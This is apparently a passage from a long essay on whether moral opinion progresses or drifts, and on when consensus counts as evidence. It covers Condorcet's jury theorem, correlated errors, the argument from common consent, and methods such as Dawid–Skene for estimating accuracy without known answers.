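Surveys have corrected old maps, and randomized trials have corrected cardiologists, but no measurement or trial plainly serves as an independent check on a moral opinion. Finding a living thing on another planet would settle whether life exists beyond Earth, but nobody can describe a discovery that would settle in the same way whether two men should be allowed to marry.

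People tend to judge past moral opinions by comparing them with their own. Most people now regard the rise in American approval of interracial marriage as progress. They may well be right, but they would also call it progress if opinion had reached their view by chance.

### A random path that looks like progress

Suppose a society has settled answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions, none of which has a right answer. Every century, each answer has a one-in-ten chance of flipping, for no reason at all. A woman in the year 2000 agrees with her society about everything and marks earlier centuries by her own answers. On average, she would give them these marks:

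| Year | Answers she would call correct, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 55 |
| 1500 | 66 |
| 1800 | 82 |
| 1900 | 90 |
| 2000 | 100 |

She sees a thousand years of moral improvement. The improvement even seems to have sped up, since society gained 11 marks in the five centuries from 1000 to 1500 and 10 in the last century. A man in the year 1000 who could foresee the same history would see a long decline, from 100 marks to 55.

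Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, suggests a way to tell such drift from real improvement. If societies gradually discover moral truths, there should be some values that societies keep or soon return to once they hold them, and that other societies slowly approach. If values only drift, no value should be hard to abandon, and trends should run in different directions in different places. Testing this would require a survey of many cultures over centuries or millennia, which would be hard to do well.

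Even a clear result would not settle whether moral opinion is progressing or only changing. François Kammerer pointed out to Schwitzgebel that something other than moral truth could pull opinion in one direction. For example, the dominance of capitalism might give history a direction that has nothing to do with morality.

### Ways of life and matters of fact

J. L. Mackie thought there was no moral truth for opinion to move toward. His argument from relativity, in *Ethics* (1977), starts with the wide differences in moral codes between societies and periods. He conceded that these differences alone prove little, since scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because their evidence is incomplete, and Mackie found it hard to believe that societies disagree about marriage for the same reason.

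Mackie thought moral judgments reflect "adherence to and participation in different ways of life", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*. In a passage that Philosophy Level's *Mackie’s Argument from Relativity* quotes, he says people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not mainly the other way round. If so, they would approve of it whether or not it was right.

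The usual reply is that many moral disputes are really about facts or circumstances. The explorer Knud Rasmussen reported meeting an Inuit woman who had borne twenty children and killed ten of them at birth. Parents who love their children may do terrible things when they can't feed them all, so the killings need not show indifference to children. People who disagree about whether God exists will disagree about what God forbids, even if they agree that people should obey God.

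Evidence can test the factual claims behind a moral opinion. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, compares two imaginary anti-Semites who both favour genocide. One believes that all Jews belong to a conspiracy to overthrow civilization, and the other believes that death is the just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Historical evidence could show that there is no conspiracy, but not what punishment is just. When a moral opinion loses support because people discover that a factual claim behind it was false, we have some reason to call the change an improvement.

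In many moral disputes, people agree about the facts and still disagree about what is right. Two people can know how a pig lives and dies on a farm and still disagree about whether to eat it. Mackie also considered the reply that all societies share a few basic principles and apply them differently. He thought it only partly successful, because people often condemn something immediately, without thinking of any principle.

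### The spread of liberal values

The American philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016) that societies have moved towards liberal values because those values are correct. He defines liberalism broadly, as the view that people are moral equals, individuals deserve respect, and gratuitous violence and coercion are wrong.

Much of Huemer's evidence is about conduct. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 in recent times. Every country has outlawed slavery. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and by the time he wrote about half were. He argues that attitudes changed as well. Respected politicians no longer settle quarrels by dueling, as Aaron Burr did in 1804 when, as vice president of the United States, he killed the former treasury secretary Alexander Hamilton over some disparaging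 remarks.

Huemer denies that this could be a random walk, because the changes fit one coherent outlook, have run in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. The steady direction is weak evidence on its own, because the imaginary woman in the year 2000 also saw a steady direction. The breadth of the change is much better evidence, since fifty isolated societies that each drifted at random would not end up with similar answers.

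His explanation assumes that people can sometimes grasp moral truths by reasoning, as they do mathematical truths, although emotion, upbringing and evolved instincts often mislead them. In each generation a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours, and many of them are writers, professors or leaders with some influence. They rarely see far beyond their own society. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions, but not atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's step, later reformers could argue for the next one, and such small corrections add up over centuries.

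Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. This depends partly on which issues come to mind. *The Narrowing Circle* warns that random data can look like a pattern, especially if someone edits them a little. Many past societies thought they had grave duties to gods and dead ancestors, and a modern liberal listing moral gains and losses would probably not think to include the decline of those duties.

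One of Huemer's examples is the softening of attitudes to adultery, which traditional religious law punished with death and which today is only grounds for divorce. This example is less clear-cut than he suggests, because the share of Americans who call extramarital sex always wrong was higher in 2018 than in the mid-1970s. He could fairly reply that hardly any of them think it should be punished with death.

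### Power, persuasion and wealth

Real societies were less isolated than the fifty imaginary ones. In *Explaining historical moral convergence*, Hopster (2019) argues that societies pushed one another in the same direction by example, negotiation and force. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired many others. Almost all governments endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), but they had negotiated it together at the United Nations just after a world war. The issues were also connected, since campaigners for women and for Black Americans both appealed to rights.

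Hopster also doubts that moral insight ended slavery. People had disputed its morality well before the abolitionist movement gained momentum. According to historical research that Hopster cites, the campaign succeeded only after the market economy had made wage labour a competitive alternative. This fits badly with the idea that recognising the wrong triggered abolition. But people can recognise a wrong long before they are willing to accept the losses from ending it, so the delay doesn't show that they lacked moral insight.

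Persuasion can also work without moral truth. Someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat may feel pressure to find a relevant difference or change their mind. Hopster thinks such demands for consistency drove many reforms, and Mackie explained moral reformers similarly. Hopster admits that consistency alone doesn't determine the direction of change, since the meat-eater could also become consistent by approving of dog fighting. According to the moral argument model, opinion moves toward positions supported by arguments about harm and fairness because those arguments appeal to more people, but it would move the same way if the arguments were mistaken.

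The economist Robin Hanson, in *Testing Moral Progress*, offers a simpler explanation: wealth changes values. National values differ along two main dimensions, one of which is closely related to average income. Countries move along that dimension as they get richer, and an unusual jump in wealth brings an unusual jump in these values. Huemer objects that rich and secure people in the past, such as aristocrats, were typically not liberal. Hanson answers that a pattern between countries need not hold within them. For instance, rich countries have much lower birth rates than poor ones, even when rich and poor people in the same country have about the same number of children.

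The World Values Survey data fit neither Huemer's explanation nor Hanson's well. Between 1981 and 2022, countries moved apart on questions about individual freedom, where Huemer would expect them to converge. *World Value Drift*, a later post by Hanson, quotes the finding that rising wealth led Western countries to put more weight on such freedom but did not have the same effect in most other countries, so wealth alone doesn't explain the change. Huemer could say that forty years is a short time and that some societies move first. That is possible, but a theory that allows centuries for convergence is hard to test.

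Hanson also argues that opinion would not follow a steady trend if people were rationally learning the truth. Someone who expects to be surer next year that war is wrong should already be surer today, so perfectly rational opinion would change only in response to surprises. This objection is weaker, because Huemer never assumes that people are perfectly rational, and a bias can wear off slowly and predictably.

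Even if wealth did cause the change, this would not show that liberal values are false. Rich countries also teach more people chemistry, and we know that this schooling brings knowledge because chemists can check their beliefs by experiment. But wealth, imitation and persuasion could together have produced much of the moral trend whether or not the values were correct. The trend is therefore good evidence that moral opinion doesn't change purely at random, but only weak evidence that it is getting closer to a truth.

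### Judging how opinion changed

Some philosophers try to avoid this problem by judging how a moral opinion changed instead of where it ended up. Philip Kitcher treats morality as something people invented to live together. In his 2011 account, as Hopster describes it, moral norms serve to solve "altruism problems", in which people fail to respond to one another's needs. On this view, a society makes progress when it solves these problems better, and it need not discover any pre-existing moral facts to do so. In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher also tests a change by asking whether people would accept it after a discussion that included everyone it affected, relied on accurate information, and required each side to try to understand the other.

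Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), argue that people extend moral concern to strangers mainly when they feel safe, and withdraw it under threats such as war, disease and scarcity. They hold that moral progress in the full sense requires people to use or improve their moral capacities, such as the ability to question a rule they grew up with, so a change that merely happens to make life better isn't enough. *Moral Teleology* emphasizes institutions more, because they can preserve moral improvements and pass them on, and it argues that moral realism can't explain this progress.

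These standards can sometimes distinguish between two changes without assuming that the later opinion is better. Around 1900, Southern states in the US took the vote away from most Black citizens while imposing segregation. In the 1960s, Black Americans helped to end segregation by campaigning publicly against it. The later change does better on Kitcher's test because the people affected took part in the argument.

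But the rule that everyone affected should take part is itself a liberal moral opinion. An inquisitor who thought that heretics led souls to hell would have seen no reason to invite them to speak. He would probably have agreed, like most people in most ages, that opinions should not rest on factual errors or contradict one another. Requiring accuracy and consistency is therefore more neutral than requiring inclusion, but it settles fewer disputes.

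Another problem with the process accounts is that some changes nearly everyone welcomes may not count as progress under them. Abraham Lincoln freed most of America's slaves as a war measure, and West Germany became a democracy under military occupation. Neither change came from a discussion in which all sides tried to understand one another. A defender of these accounts can say that people in such a discussion would have accepted both changes, but people are likely to draw on the moral views they already have when they predict how an imaginary discussion would end.

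### Wrongs that nobody notices

Even if moral opinion has improved, it may still be far from correct. Williams argues that present-day Western societies, and the United States in particular, are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. By this he means wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale, and the responsibility of many people.

Williams's inductive argument is that almost every other society has had terrible moral blind spots. The Romans kept slaves and crucified people, yet congratulated themselves on being civilized because they had given up human sacrifice. Many crusaders and conquistadors probably also believed they were doing good. He adds that a generation without blind spots would probably have been raised by one with very few, whereas his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

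Like Laudan's list of failed theories, this argument judges past opinion by present opinion, but its conclusion holds even if present opinion is wrong. If our values are right, almost every earlier society was badly wrong while feeling sure of itself, so feeling sure is a poor guide. If our values are wrong, we too are mistaken while feeling sure.

We could expect to avoid similar errors only if we had some reason to think we are better placed than earlier generations were. On Huemer's account, errors tend to shrink over time, which would give us such a reason. However, *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) points out that if people are still improving, there are probably wrongs they don't yet see.

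Williams's disjunctive argument doesn't rely on history. A society could be badly wrong about prisons, world poverty, animals, future generations and much else, often in either of two directions. For example, if abortion is as bad as murder, the US has tolerated about a million murders a year. If it is harmless, the country may have pressured large numbers of women into having unplanned children. In a footnote, Williams raises the possibility that every human brain contains a second consciousness enslaved by the dominant one.

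Suppose there are 15 such issues, and we are 95 per cent confident about each that our society is not committing a catastrophe. If the issues are independent, the chance that it is committing none is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. Williams thinks this is too high, because the real list is longer and some of the possible errors exclude each other. If no two of the 15 could occur together, the chance would be 25 per cent.

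But moral errors may not be independent. Someone whose opinions on all 15 issues depend on a single assumption might be right about everything or wrong about everything. If they were 95 per cent confident in that assumption, their chance of being right on all 15 issues would also be 95 per cent. The result also depends on the starting figure, since 99 per cent confidence on each of 15 independent issues would give an 86 per cent chance of being right on all of them. Because these figures are only illustrations, the argument can show that small doubts add up, but not that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

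The argument also assumes moral realism, as Williams acknowledges. If Mackie was right that there are no moral truths, a society cannot unknowingly violate them, though people may still come to hate what earlier generations did.

People who accept the conclusion still can't tell from it which practice to give up. Many of the possible mistakes lie in opposite directions, so the argument gives little reason to become stricter or more lenient about any one of them. Williams recommends treating intellectual progress on moral questions as urgent and keeping enough savings and flexibility to change course quickly once somebody finds the error.

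### Drift and survival

Hanson has a different worry, which he calls cultural drift. In the past, there were many small cultures, and those with harmful customs tended to lose people to hunger, disease and war, or to copy more successful neighbours. Today much of the world shares a few large cultures, and peace and wealth protect them from the consequences of bad customs. Hanson thinks values now change quickly with little to correct them, and points to falling birth rates as a sign. His interviewer, in the introduction to *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, describes this as a threat to civilization.

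In *Directed Culture Trials*, a post of 15 October 2026, Hanson warns that civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". He returned to the subject on 26 October in a post on deliberate attempts to shape culture.

A reader commenting in *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* disputes the prediction that groups with many children, such as the Amish, will dominate within two centuries. Much can happen in that time, and the Amish may become more liberal as their numbers grow.

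Hanson's standard has the advantage that people can measure it, unlike moral truth, by counting births and seeing which cultures last. But a practice can last, or help a culture last, and still be wrong. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and a custom that treats women badly could raise the birth rate. Evidence of drift might therefore show that a society's values endanger it without showing that they are wrong.

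Hanson wants more variety between cultures, so that the world doesn't depend on one set of values. In *World Value Drift* he calls it mildly good news that Asia and Africa have not followed the West on individual freedom. He still thinks there is far too little variety, and he expects it to shrink, because elites everywhere are probably closer to Western values and other people eventually tend to follow elites.

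## When is wide agreement evidence of truth?

If elites everywhere move closer to Western values, as Hanson expects, people around the world will agree more than they do now. They might agree because they have all found the truth, or because they have all listened to the same people. The same doubt applies to agreement about facts, where it is easier to work out how much evidence a consensus provides.

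### The likelihood ratio

Wide agreement supports a claim only to the extent that people would have been less likely to agree on it if it were false. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the probability of the agreement if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then learn that nearly everyone who has studied it accepts it. Suppose also that such a consensus would form with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. Among 100 true claims and 100 false ones, a consensus would form on 90 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. Of the 120 accepted claims, 90 are true, so your confidence should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. If the probability of consensus were 0.9 either way, a consensus would form on 90 true claims and 90 false ones, and your confidence should stay at 50 per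 cent.

In the first case the likelihood ratio is 3, so a consensus triples your starting odds. If you had thought the claim only 10 per cent likely, your odds would rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a probability of 25 per cent. You could then give the consensus its full weight and still think the claim was probably false. If people had studied the claim and no consensus had formed, then with the same figures and an even starting point, your confidence should fall to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5 per cent.

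Nobody can measure these probabilities for most real beliefs, but we can sometimes see that the ratio is close to 1. Soviet biologists in 1949 would have published much the same opinions about heredity whether or not genes existed, because the Central Committee had approved Lysenko's report. American geologists' agreement on continental drift in the late 1960s was much better evidence, because it depended on what their measurements showed.

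### Condorcet's jury theorem

The size of the group matters only if a larger group is less likely to agree on something false. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that this can happen. His *jury theorem* concerns people who vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is more than half, and whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, the majority is then more likely to be right the larger the group is, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. (The group needs an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

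If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 101 such people, as with the 101 farmers who shared their trial results, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. The votes behave like tosses of a coin weighted slightly towards the right answer. A few tosses can easily come out wrong, but over many tosses the share of right answers settles near 60 per cent, safely above half. Even a tiny advantage is enough in a large group. If each person is right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 58 per cent of the time in a group of 101, but about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 10,001.

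By the same arithmetic, if a group's members are usually wrong, its majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows. If each person is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2 per cent of the time. The voters needn't all be equally accurate. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that the result in a very large group depends on whether the voters' average chance of being right is above or below half. Only 23 per cent of Greeks in the European Commission's survey knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses. A panel of 101 Greeks chosen at random would almost never have a majority for the right answer, and a larger panel would do even worse.

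Condorcet's theorem also doesn't explain why a consensus forms. A thousand independent people who are each right 60 per cent of the time will split about 600 to 400, which is a clear majority but not a consensus. If 950 of them agree, either the question was much easier than the 60 per cent figure implies or something influenced them all in the same direction.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. In *Consensus Gentium* (2011), the American philosopher Thomas Kelly gives the example of ten people who each work out a difficult sum and all get 138. He points out that we can be confident of this answer without knowing what the sum was. If one of the ten had got a different answer, he should normally give it up, even if he were the best mathematician in the group, because it is more likely that he slipped once than that the other nine separately made mistakes that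 led to the same number.

Suppose each person gets the sum right 60 per cent of the time, and the mistakes are spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, so that each wrong answer comes up 2 per cent of the time. If two people both get 138, the likelihood ratio for 138 over any other particular answer is (0.6 / 0.02)², or 900. For a yes-or-no question, with the same accuracy, it would be (0.6 / 0.4)², or 2.25. Agreement can be evidence even among people who are usually wrong. If each were right only 20 per cent of the time, and each wrong answer came up 4 per cent of the time, the ratio for the sum would still be 25.

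### Shared error

All these results assume that people make their mistakes independently. If one of Kelly's ten people did the sum and the other nine copied, their ten answers are no stronger evidence than one. An information cascade has nearly the same effect.

People who never copy each other or even meet can still make the same mistakes. The encyclopedia lists several reasons, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and conditions such as heat or noise that affect everyone's judgement. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine a trial in which sunny weather inclines every juror to think better of the defendant. Even if a secret ballot kept the jurors from influencing one another's votes, the weather would still influence them all. Their opinions lack *conditional independence*, which means that, given the true answer, one person's error does not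 change the probability of another's. If the defendant is guilty and one juror wrongly votes to acquit, the day is more likely to be sunny, so the next juror is more likely to make the same mistake.

Statisticians can express the effect of shared error as a smaller number of independent opinions. If *n* people give opinions, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, then:

effective number of independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

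The formula comes from how much the group's share of right answers varies from question to question. Each person scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the group's share of right answers is its average score. If *v* is the variance of one person's score, the variance of the average is *v* / *n* when the *n* people are independent, and *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* when each pair of scores has correlation *r*. The effective number is the size of the independent group whose average has the same variance as the correlated group's.

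| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit for any crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand people count as about ten independent ones, and a million would count as hardly any more. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that this effective number can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Yet a correlation of 0.1 is easy to miss. Among people who are wrong 40 per cent of the time, it means that if one person is wrong, the chance that another is wrong too rises from 40 to 46 per cent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found a similar limit for people who estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales, when their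 errors are correlated.

### How much dependence can a majority survive?

According to *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017), Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a very large majority is still almost certain to be right if the dependence between voters is small enough on average. For example, a town of 10,000 people living in households of four has 2,500 independent opinions if members of a household always vote alike but households vote independently. A larger town of the same kind would have more. If everyone relied on the same newspaper instead, the number of independent opinions might not grow with the town at all.

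Ladha also found that dependence between votes can sometimes help. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) explains that two groups that tend to make different mistakes can offset each other's errors, even if some of the voters know little. Ladha later showed that, under broad conditions, a majority still does better than a single voter when all votes are equally correlated with one another, although the advantage shrinks as the correlation rises.

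The average correlation between people's errors isn't enough to determine how often the majority is right. For example, people in two very large crowds could be right 60 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.1 between their errors. In the first crowd, 75.5 per cent of people are right on half of the questions and 44.5 per cent are right on the other half, so the majority is right half the time, which is less often than one person chosen at random. In the second crowd, everyone is right on 13 per cent of the questions and 54 per cent of people are right on each of the rest, so the majority is always right. The effective number of opinions is the same in both crowds, so it is useful as a warning about shared error but doesn't measure how often a majority is wrong.

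Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the jury theorem that allows for misleading evidence. Each person is more likely to be right than wrong on easy questions, but more likely to be wrong on hard ones because the evidence is misleading. A team of doctors judging whether a woman is pregnant faces a hard question if her test has given a false negative. Suppose 80 per cent of questions are easy, with each person right 60 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent are hard, with each person right 40 per cent of the time. One person is right on 56 per cent of questions overall, and the majority in a group of 101 is right on about 79 per cent. However large the group, its majority will never be right on more than 80 per cent, because a larger group is also more likely to get the hard questions wrong. If hard questions were more common than easy ones, adding people would make the majority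 less reliable.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that hard questions should be the less common kind, because people who noticed they were usually wrong could reverse their answers. But people can do this only if they find out they were wrong, as the surveyors of ancient Changsha could and doctors who recited incantations over snake bites mostly could not.

Whether bacteria could live in the stomach was a hard question for gastroenterologists, and after 1954 many of them relied on Eddy Palmer's large study, which had missed the bacteria. Asking a thousand of these doctors would have been little better than asking Palmer. Pivato describes a proof by Dietrich and Christian List that voters, however many there are, can't be more reliable than the few sources on which they all rely.

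Reading the same journals and discussing the same results makes scientists' errors more alike, but it usually also makes each scientist more likely to be right. If a thousand doctors are each right 95 per cent of the time because they have all read one excellent trial, their agreement is hardly more reliable than one doctor's opinion, but that opinion is already very reliable. The quality of the evidence behind an expert consensus therefore matters more than the number of experts who accept it.

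### The argument from common consent

Long before Condorcet, philosophers used wide agreement as an argument for religion. In Plato's *Laws*, a character cites the fact that both Greeks and barbarians believe in the gods as one proof that the gods exist. Cicero and Seneca defended versions of this *argument from common consent*, that whatever all peoples believe is true. Most philosophers now ignore it or treat it as a fallacy.

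Kelly defends a modest version of the argument from widespread belief to God's existence. A large majority of the world's people believe in God, about 88 per cent by one sociologist's estimate, and Kelly asks whether this is significant evidence that God exists. The argument doesn't require everyone to believe, and it is meant to provide evidence rather than proof. Kelly thinks the majority's belief is significant evidence only if the best explanation of why so many people believe includes the fact that they are right. An atheist could accept that it is evidence and still think that other evidence, such as the amount of suffering in the world, outweighs it.

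Mill thought other people's opinions were only second-hand evidence, which should lead a thinker to examine the reasons behind them. Kelly replies that those opinions are still useful to someone who has examined the reasons, because anyone can misjudge evidence. If you check a sum carefully and nine other people get a different answer from the same figures, you have reason to suspect that you made a mistake.

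Some atheists say that non-believers are better informed, so their opinions should count for more. Kelly answers that many less informed people can still outweigh a few who know more. Contestants on the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* could ask the studio audience or phone a friend they had chosen as an expert. The audience was right 91 per cent of the time and the friend about 65 per cent. But Kelly admits the comparison is imperfect, because audience members chose their answers separately, while most believers learned their religion from others.

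Kelly considers this lack of independence the best objection to the argument. If birth rates in Muslim countries had been twice as high in recent decades, there would be many more Muslims today, but nobody thinks the case for Islam would be any stronger.

Kelly suggests two replies. One is that people often keep their religion after they are old enough to question it. Children learn from teachers that 2 + 2 = 4, but teaching alone doesn't explain why it still seems true to them as adults. Kelly thinks the persistence of religious belief may also need explaining, though he finds it much less impressive. This persistence is weak evidence at best, because Christians and Muslims persist in contradictory beliefs about whether Jesus died on the cross. In some places, people who lose their faith also have strong reasons to hide the loss.

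The other reply is that peoples who had little contact with one another came to believe in God separately. This reply is better because it identifies some agreement that people can't have copied. But anthropologists have debated whether some of these peoples believed in God or European visitors read their own religion into what they heard. The agreement is also vague, because isolated peoples who believed in some kind of god gave their gods different names, histories and demands. They are more like ten people who agree only that the answer is large than ten people who all get 138.

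A critic can also offer another explanation for the belief. Freud thought that people believe in God because they want a better father than the one they had, and Marx thought that religion consoles them for material hardship. Kelly doubts these theories, but points out that a rival explanation weakens the argument if it is plausible, even if it is unproven. Each one is a reason to think that many people would have believed in God even if there were none, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1. Kelly reaches no firm verdict on how strong the argument is. Meierding argues that the reasoning is valid using Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the likelihood ratio calculations above. That is easy to accept, but most of the dispute is about how probable it is that people would believe in God if God didn't exist, and the theorem can't supply that probability.

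### Societies with little contact

The appeal to isolated peoples is a sound method, even if it doesn't settle whether God exists. Suppose the correlation between people's errors is 0.1 within a society and zero between societies that have never met. Twenty thousand people in one society then count as about ten independent opinions. The same number of people spread across twenty isolated societies of a thousand each count as about 198.

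Agreement among societies is stronger evidence when they reached it independently. Suppose a society would reach a consensus on a claim with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.3 if it were false. If five isolated societies all reach that consensus, the likelihood ratio is 3⁵, or 243, and someone who started at 50 per cent confidence should now be more than 99 per cent confident. If four of the five adopted the belief from the fifth along with its schoolbooks, the ratio is about 3, as it would be for one society, and that person should be about 75 per cent confident.

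The ancient Egyptians and the Maya both used a calendar year of 365 days, although neither people is known to have crossed the ocean between them. They could easily have settled on different numbers, so the best explanation is that both had counted the days between one return of the seasons and the next.

But people in societies that have never met still have much the same senses and may share the same biases. Kelly credits the philosopher Hartry Field with pointing out that if two people will always respond to evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence, even if neither has influenced the other. The same is true of two societies. Kelly imagines a world in which everyone is born believing in God because the belief helped their ancestors survive, for reasons unrelated to its truth. Every isolated people in that world would believe in God whether or not God existed.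 Their agreement would be more impressive, Kelly argues, if they had been born without the belief and all acquired it from experience.

People can make the same mistake even when they form their beliefs from experience. Peoples in the Americas and the Pacific who had never heard of Ptolemy generally believed, as he did, that the Sun moved across the sky above a motionless Earth. The ground feels still everywhere, so each people would have believed this whether or not the Earth moved. The likelihood ratio for each society's belief is therefore close to 1, and multiplying many such ratios still gives a result close to 1.

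Comparing societies can expose a local bias, because people elsewhere will disagree, but it can't expose a bias that all humans share. Finding that kind of bias takes an independent check. In 1851 the French physicist Léon Foucault hung a heavy pendulum from the dome of the Panthéon in Paris. Astronomers had long known that the Earth turns, but visitors could now watch the pendulum's swing slowly change direction as the floor turned beneath it, even though the floor felt still.

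## How can accuracy be estimated without knowing the right answers?

Foucault's pendulum provided physical evidence that the Earth rotates, but most disputed beliefs have no such independent check, so people's answers are often the only evidence available. Those answers can still show how accurate people are, because people who know the truth about something tend to agree with one another.

If two societies agree on 74 per cent of yes-or-no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 26 per cent, but their answers alone don't show which society made more mistakes. Comparing both with a third society can show this, as long as all three make their mistakes independently.

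### Three societies

Suppose three societies have never met, and each has a consensus answer to every question on a long yes-or-no list. Let *p*₁ be the first society's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right, and let *a*₁₂ be the share of questions on which the first two societies agree. Assume that errors are symmetric, so that each society is as likely to be right when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Assume also that the societies' errors are independent of one another, conditional on the true answer.

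Two societies agree on a yes-or-no question when both are right or both are wrong:

*a*₁₂ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Doubling both sides, subtracting 1 and rearranging gives:

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1)

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is a society's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones. It is 1 for a society that is always right and 0 for one that answers by tossing a coin. The other two pairs of societies have equations of the same form, so there are three equations for three unknown accuracies. If we multiply the equations for the two pairs that include the first society and divide by the equation for the remaining pair, *p*₂ and *p*₃ cancel out:

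(2*p*₁ − 1)² = (2*a*₁₂ − 1)(2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the first and second societies agree on 74 per cent of questions, the first and third on 66 per cent, and the second and third on 62 per cent. The right-hand side is then 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root, 2*p*₁ − 1, is 0.8, so the first society is right on 90 per cent of the questions. For the second society, 2*p*₂ − 1 is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so it is right on 80 per cent. For the third, 2*p*₃ − 1 is 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4, so it is right on 70 per cent.

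These agreement rates would be the same if the three accuracies were 10, 20 and 30 per cent, because societies that are usually wrong about yes-or-no questions also tend to agree. To rule this out, we have to assume that every society does better than chance. When all three agreement rates are above half, we only need to know that one society does, since a society that was usually wrong would disagree with that one more often than not. But the assumption fails on questions where the evidence misleads everyone, such as whether the Earth moves.

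The list of questions also has to be long, because with 100 questions, chance alone will often move an agreement rate by four or five points. If the last rate had been 58 per cent instead of 62, the first society's estimated accuracy would have been 99 per cent instead of 90.

### When the societies share mistakes

Suppose the first two societies start using the same schoolbooks. Their accuracies stay at 90 and 80 per cent, but they now make more of the same mistakes, which raises their agreement from 74 to 80 per cent. The formula then overestimates their accuracies, at about 95 and 84 per cent, and underestimates that of the third, independent society, at about 68 per cent.

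A very strong shared bias can be detected. If the first two societies agreed on more than 87.5 per cent of questions, the formula would put the first society's accuracy above 100 per cent. A milder bias cannot be detected, because within that limit the three equations always have a solution for the three unknowns.

A fourth society makes it possible to test for independence, since it adds three equations and only one unknown. Write *c*₁₂ for 2*a*₁₂ − 1, and so on for the other pairs. If all four societies make independent mistakes, then:

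*c*₁₂ × *c*₃₄ = *c*₁₃ × *c*₂₄ = *c*₁₄ × *c*₂₃

If the fourth society is right 75 per cent of the time, each of these products is 0.096 before the schoolbooks arrive. Afterwards the first product is 0.12 and the other two are unchanged. We would know that something was wrong with either the first and second societies or the third and fourth, but not which pair.

Comparing more societies cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share to the same degree. If scholars in four cities had all learned astronomy from Ptolemy, the formula would measure how well each city's scholars had learned Ptolemy's answers, even where those answers were wrong.

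Differences in difficulty between questions also inflate the estimates. If three independent societies are each right on 95 per cent of the easy half of the questions and 55 per cent of the hard half, each has a true accuracy of 75 per cent, but the formula gives 82 per cent.

### Doctors' ratings

Statisticians first needed such methods for medicine, where doctors often disagree about a patient and nobody knows who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the ratings alone. A simple version of the procedure has four steps:

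1. Take the most common rating for each patient as a provisional truth.
2. Count how often each doctor departs from it and in which direction, for example by calling sick patients healthy.
3. Use these error rates to work out how probable each possible condition is for each patient, so that better doctors count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

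This method works even when one kind of error is more common than the other. Suppose a cautious doctor calls half of the sick patients sick, but only 2 per cent of the healthy ones. A diagnosis of sickness from this doctor is strong evidence, because its likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.02, or 25, while a diagnosis of health has a ratio of only about 2 in favour of health.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* applies the model to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health and dentists' assessments of teeth. According to the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, the "doctors" in the model can also be diagnostic tests.

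The procedure can correct for one doctor's unusual habits because the other doctors don't share them, but it can't correct a mistake that most of them make. Someone using it in 1980 would have concluded that the stomach was free of bacteria and that Robin Warren, who kept seeing them, was an unreliable pathologist.

### Two tests and two populations

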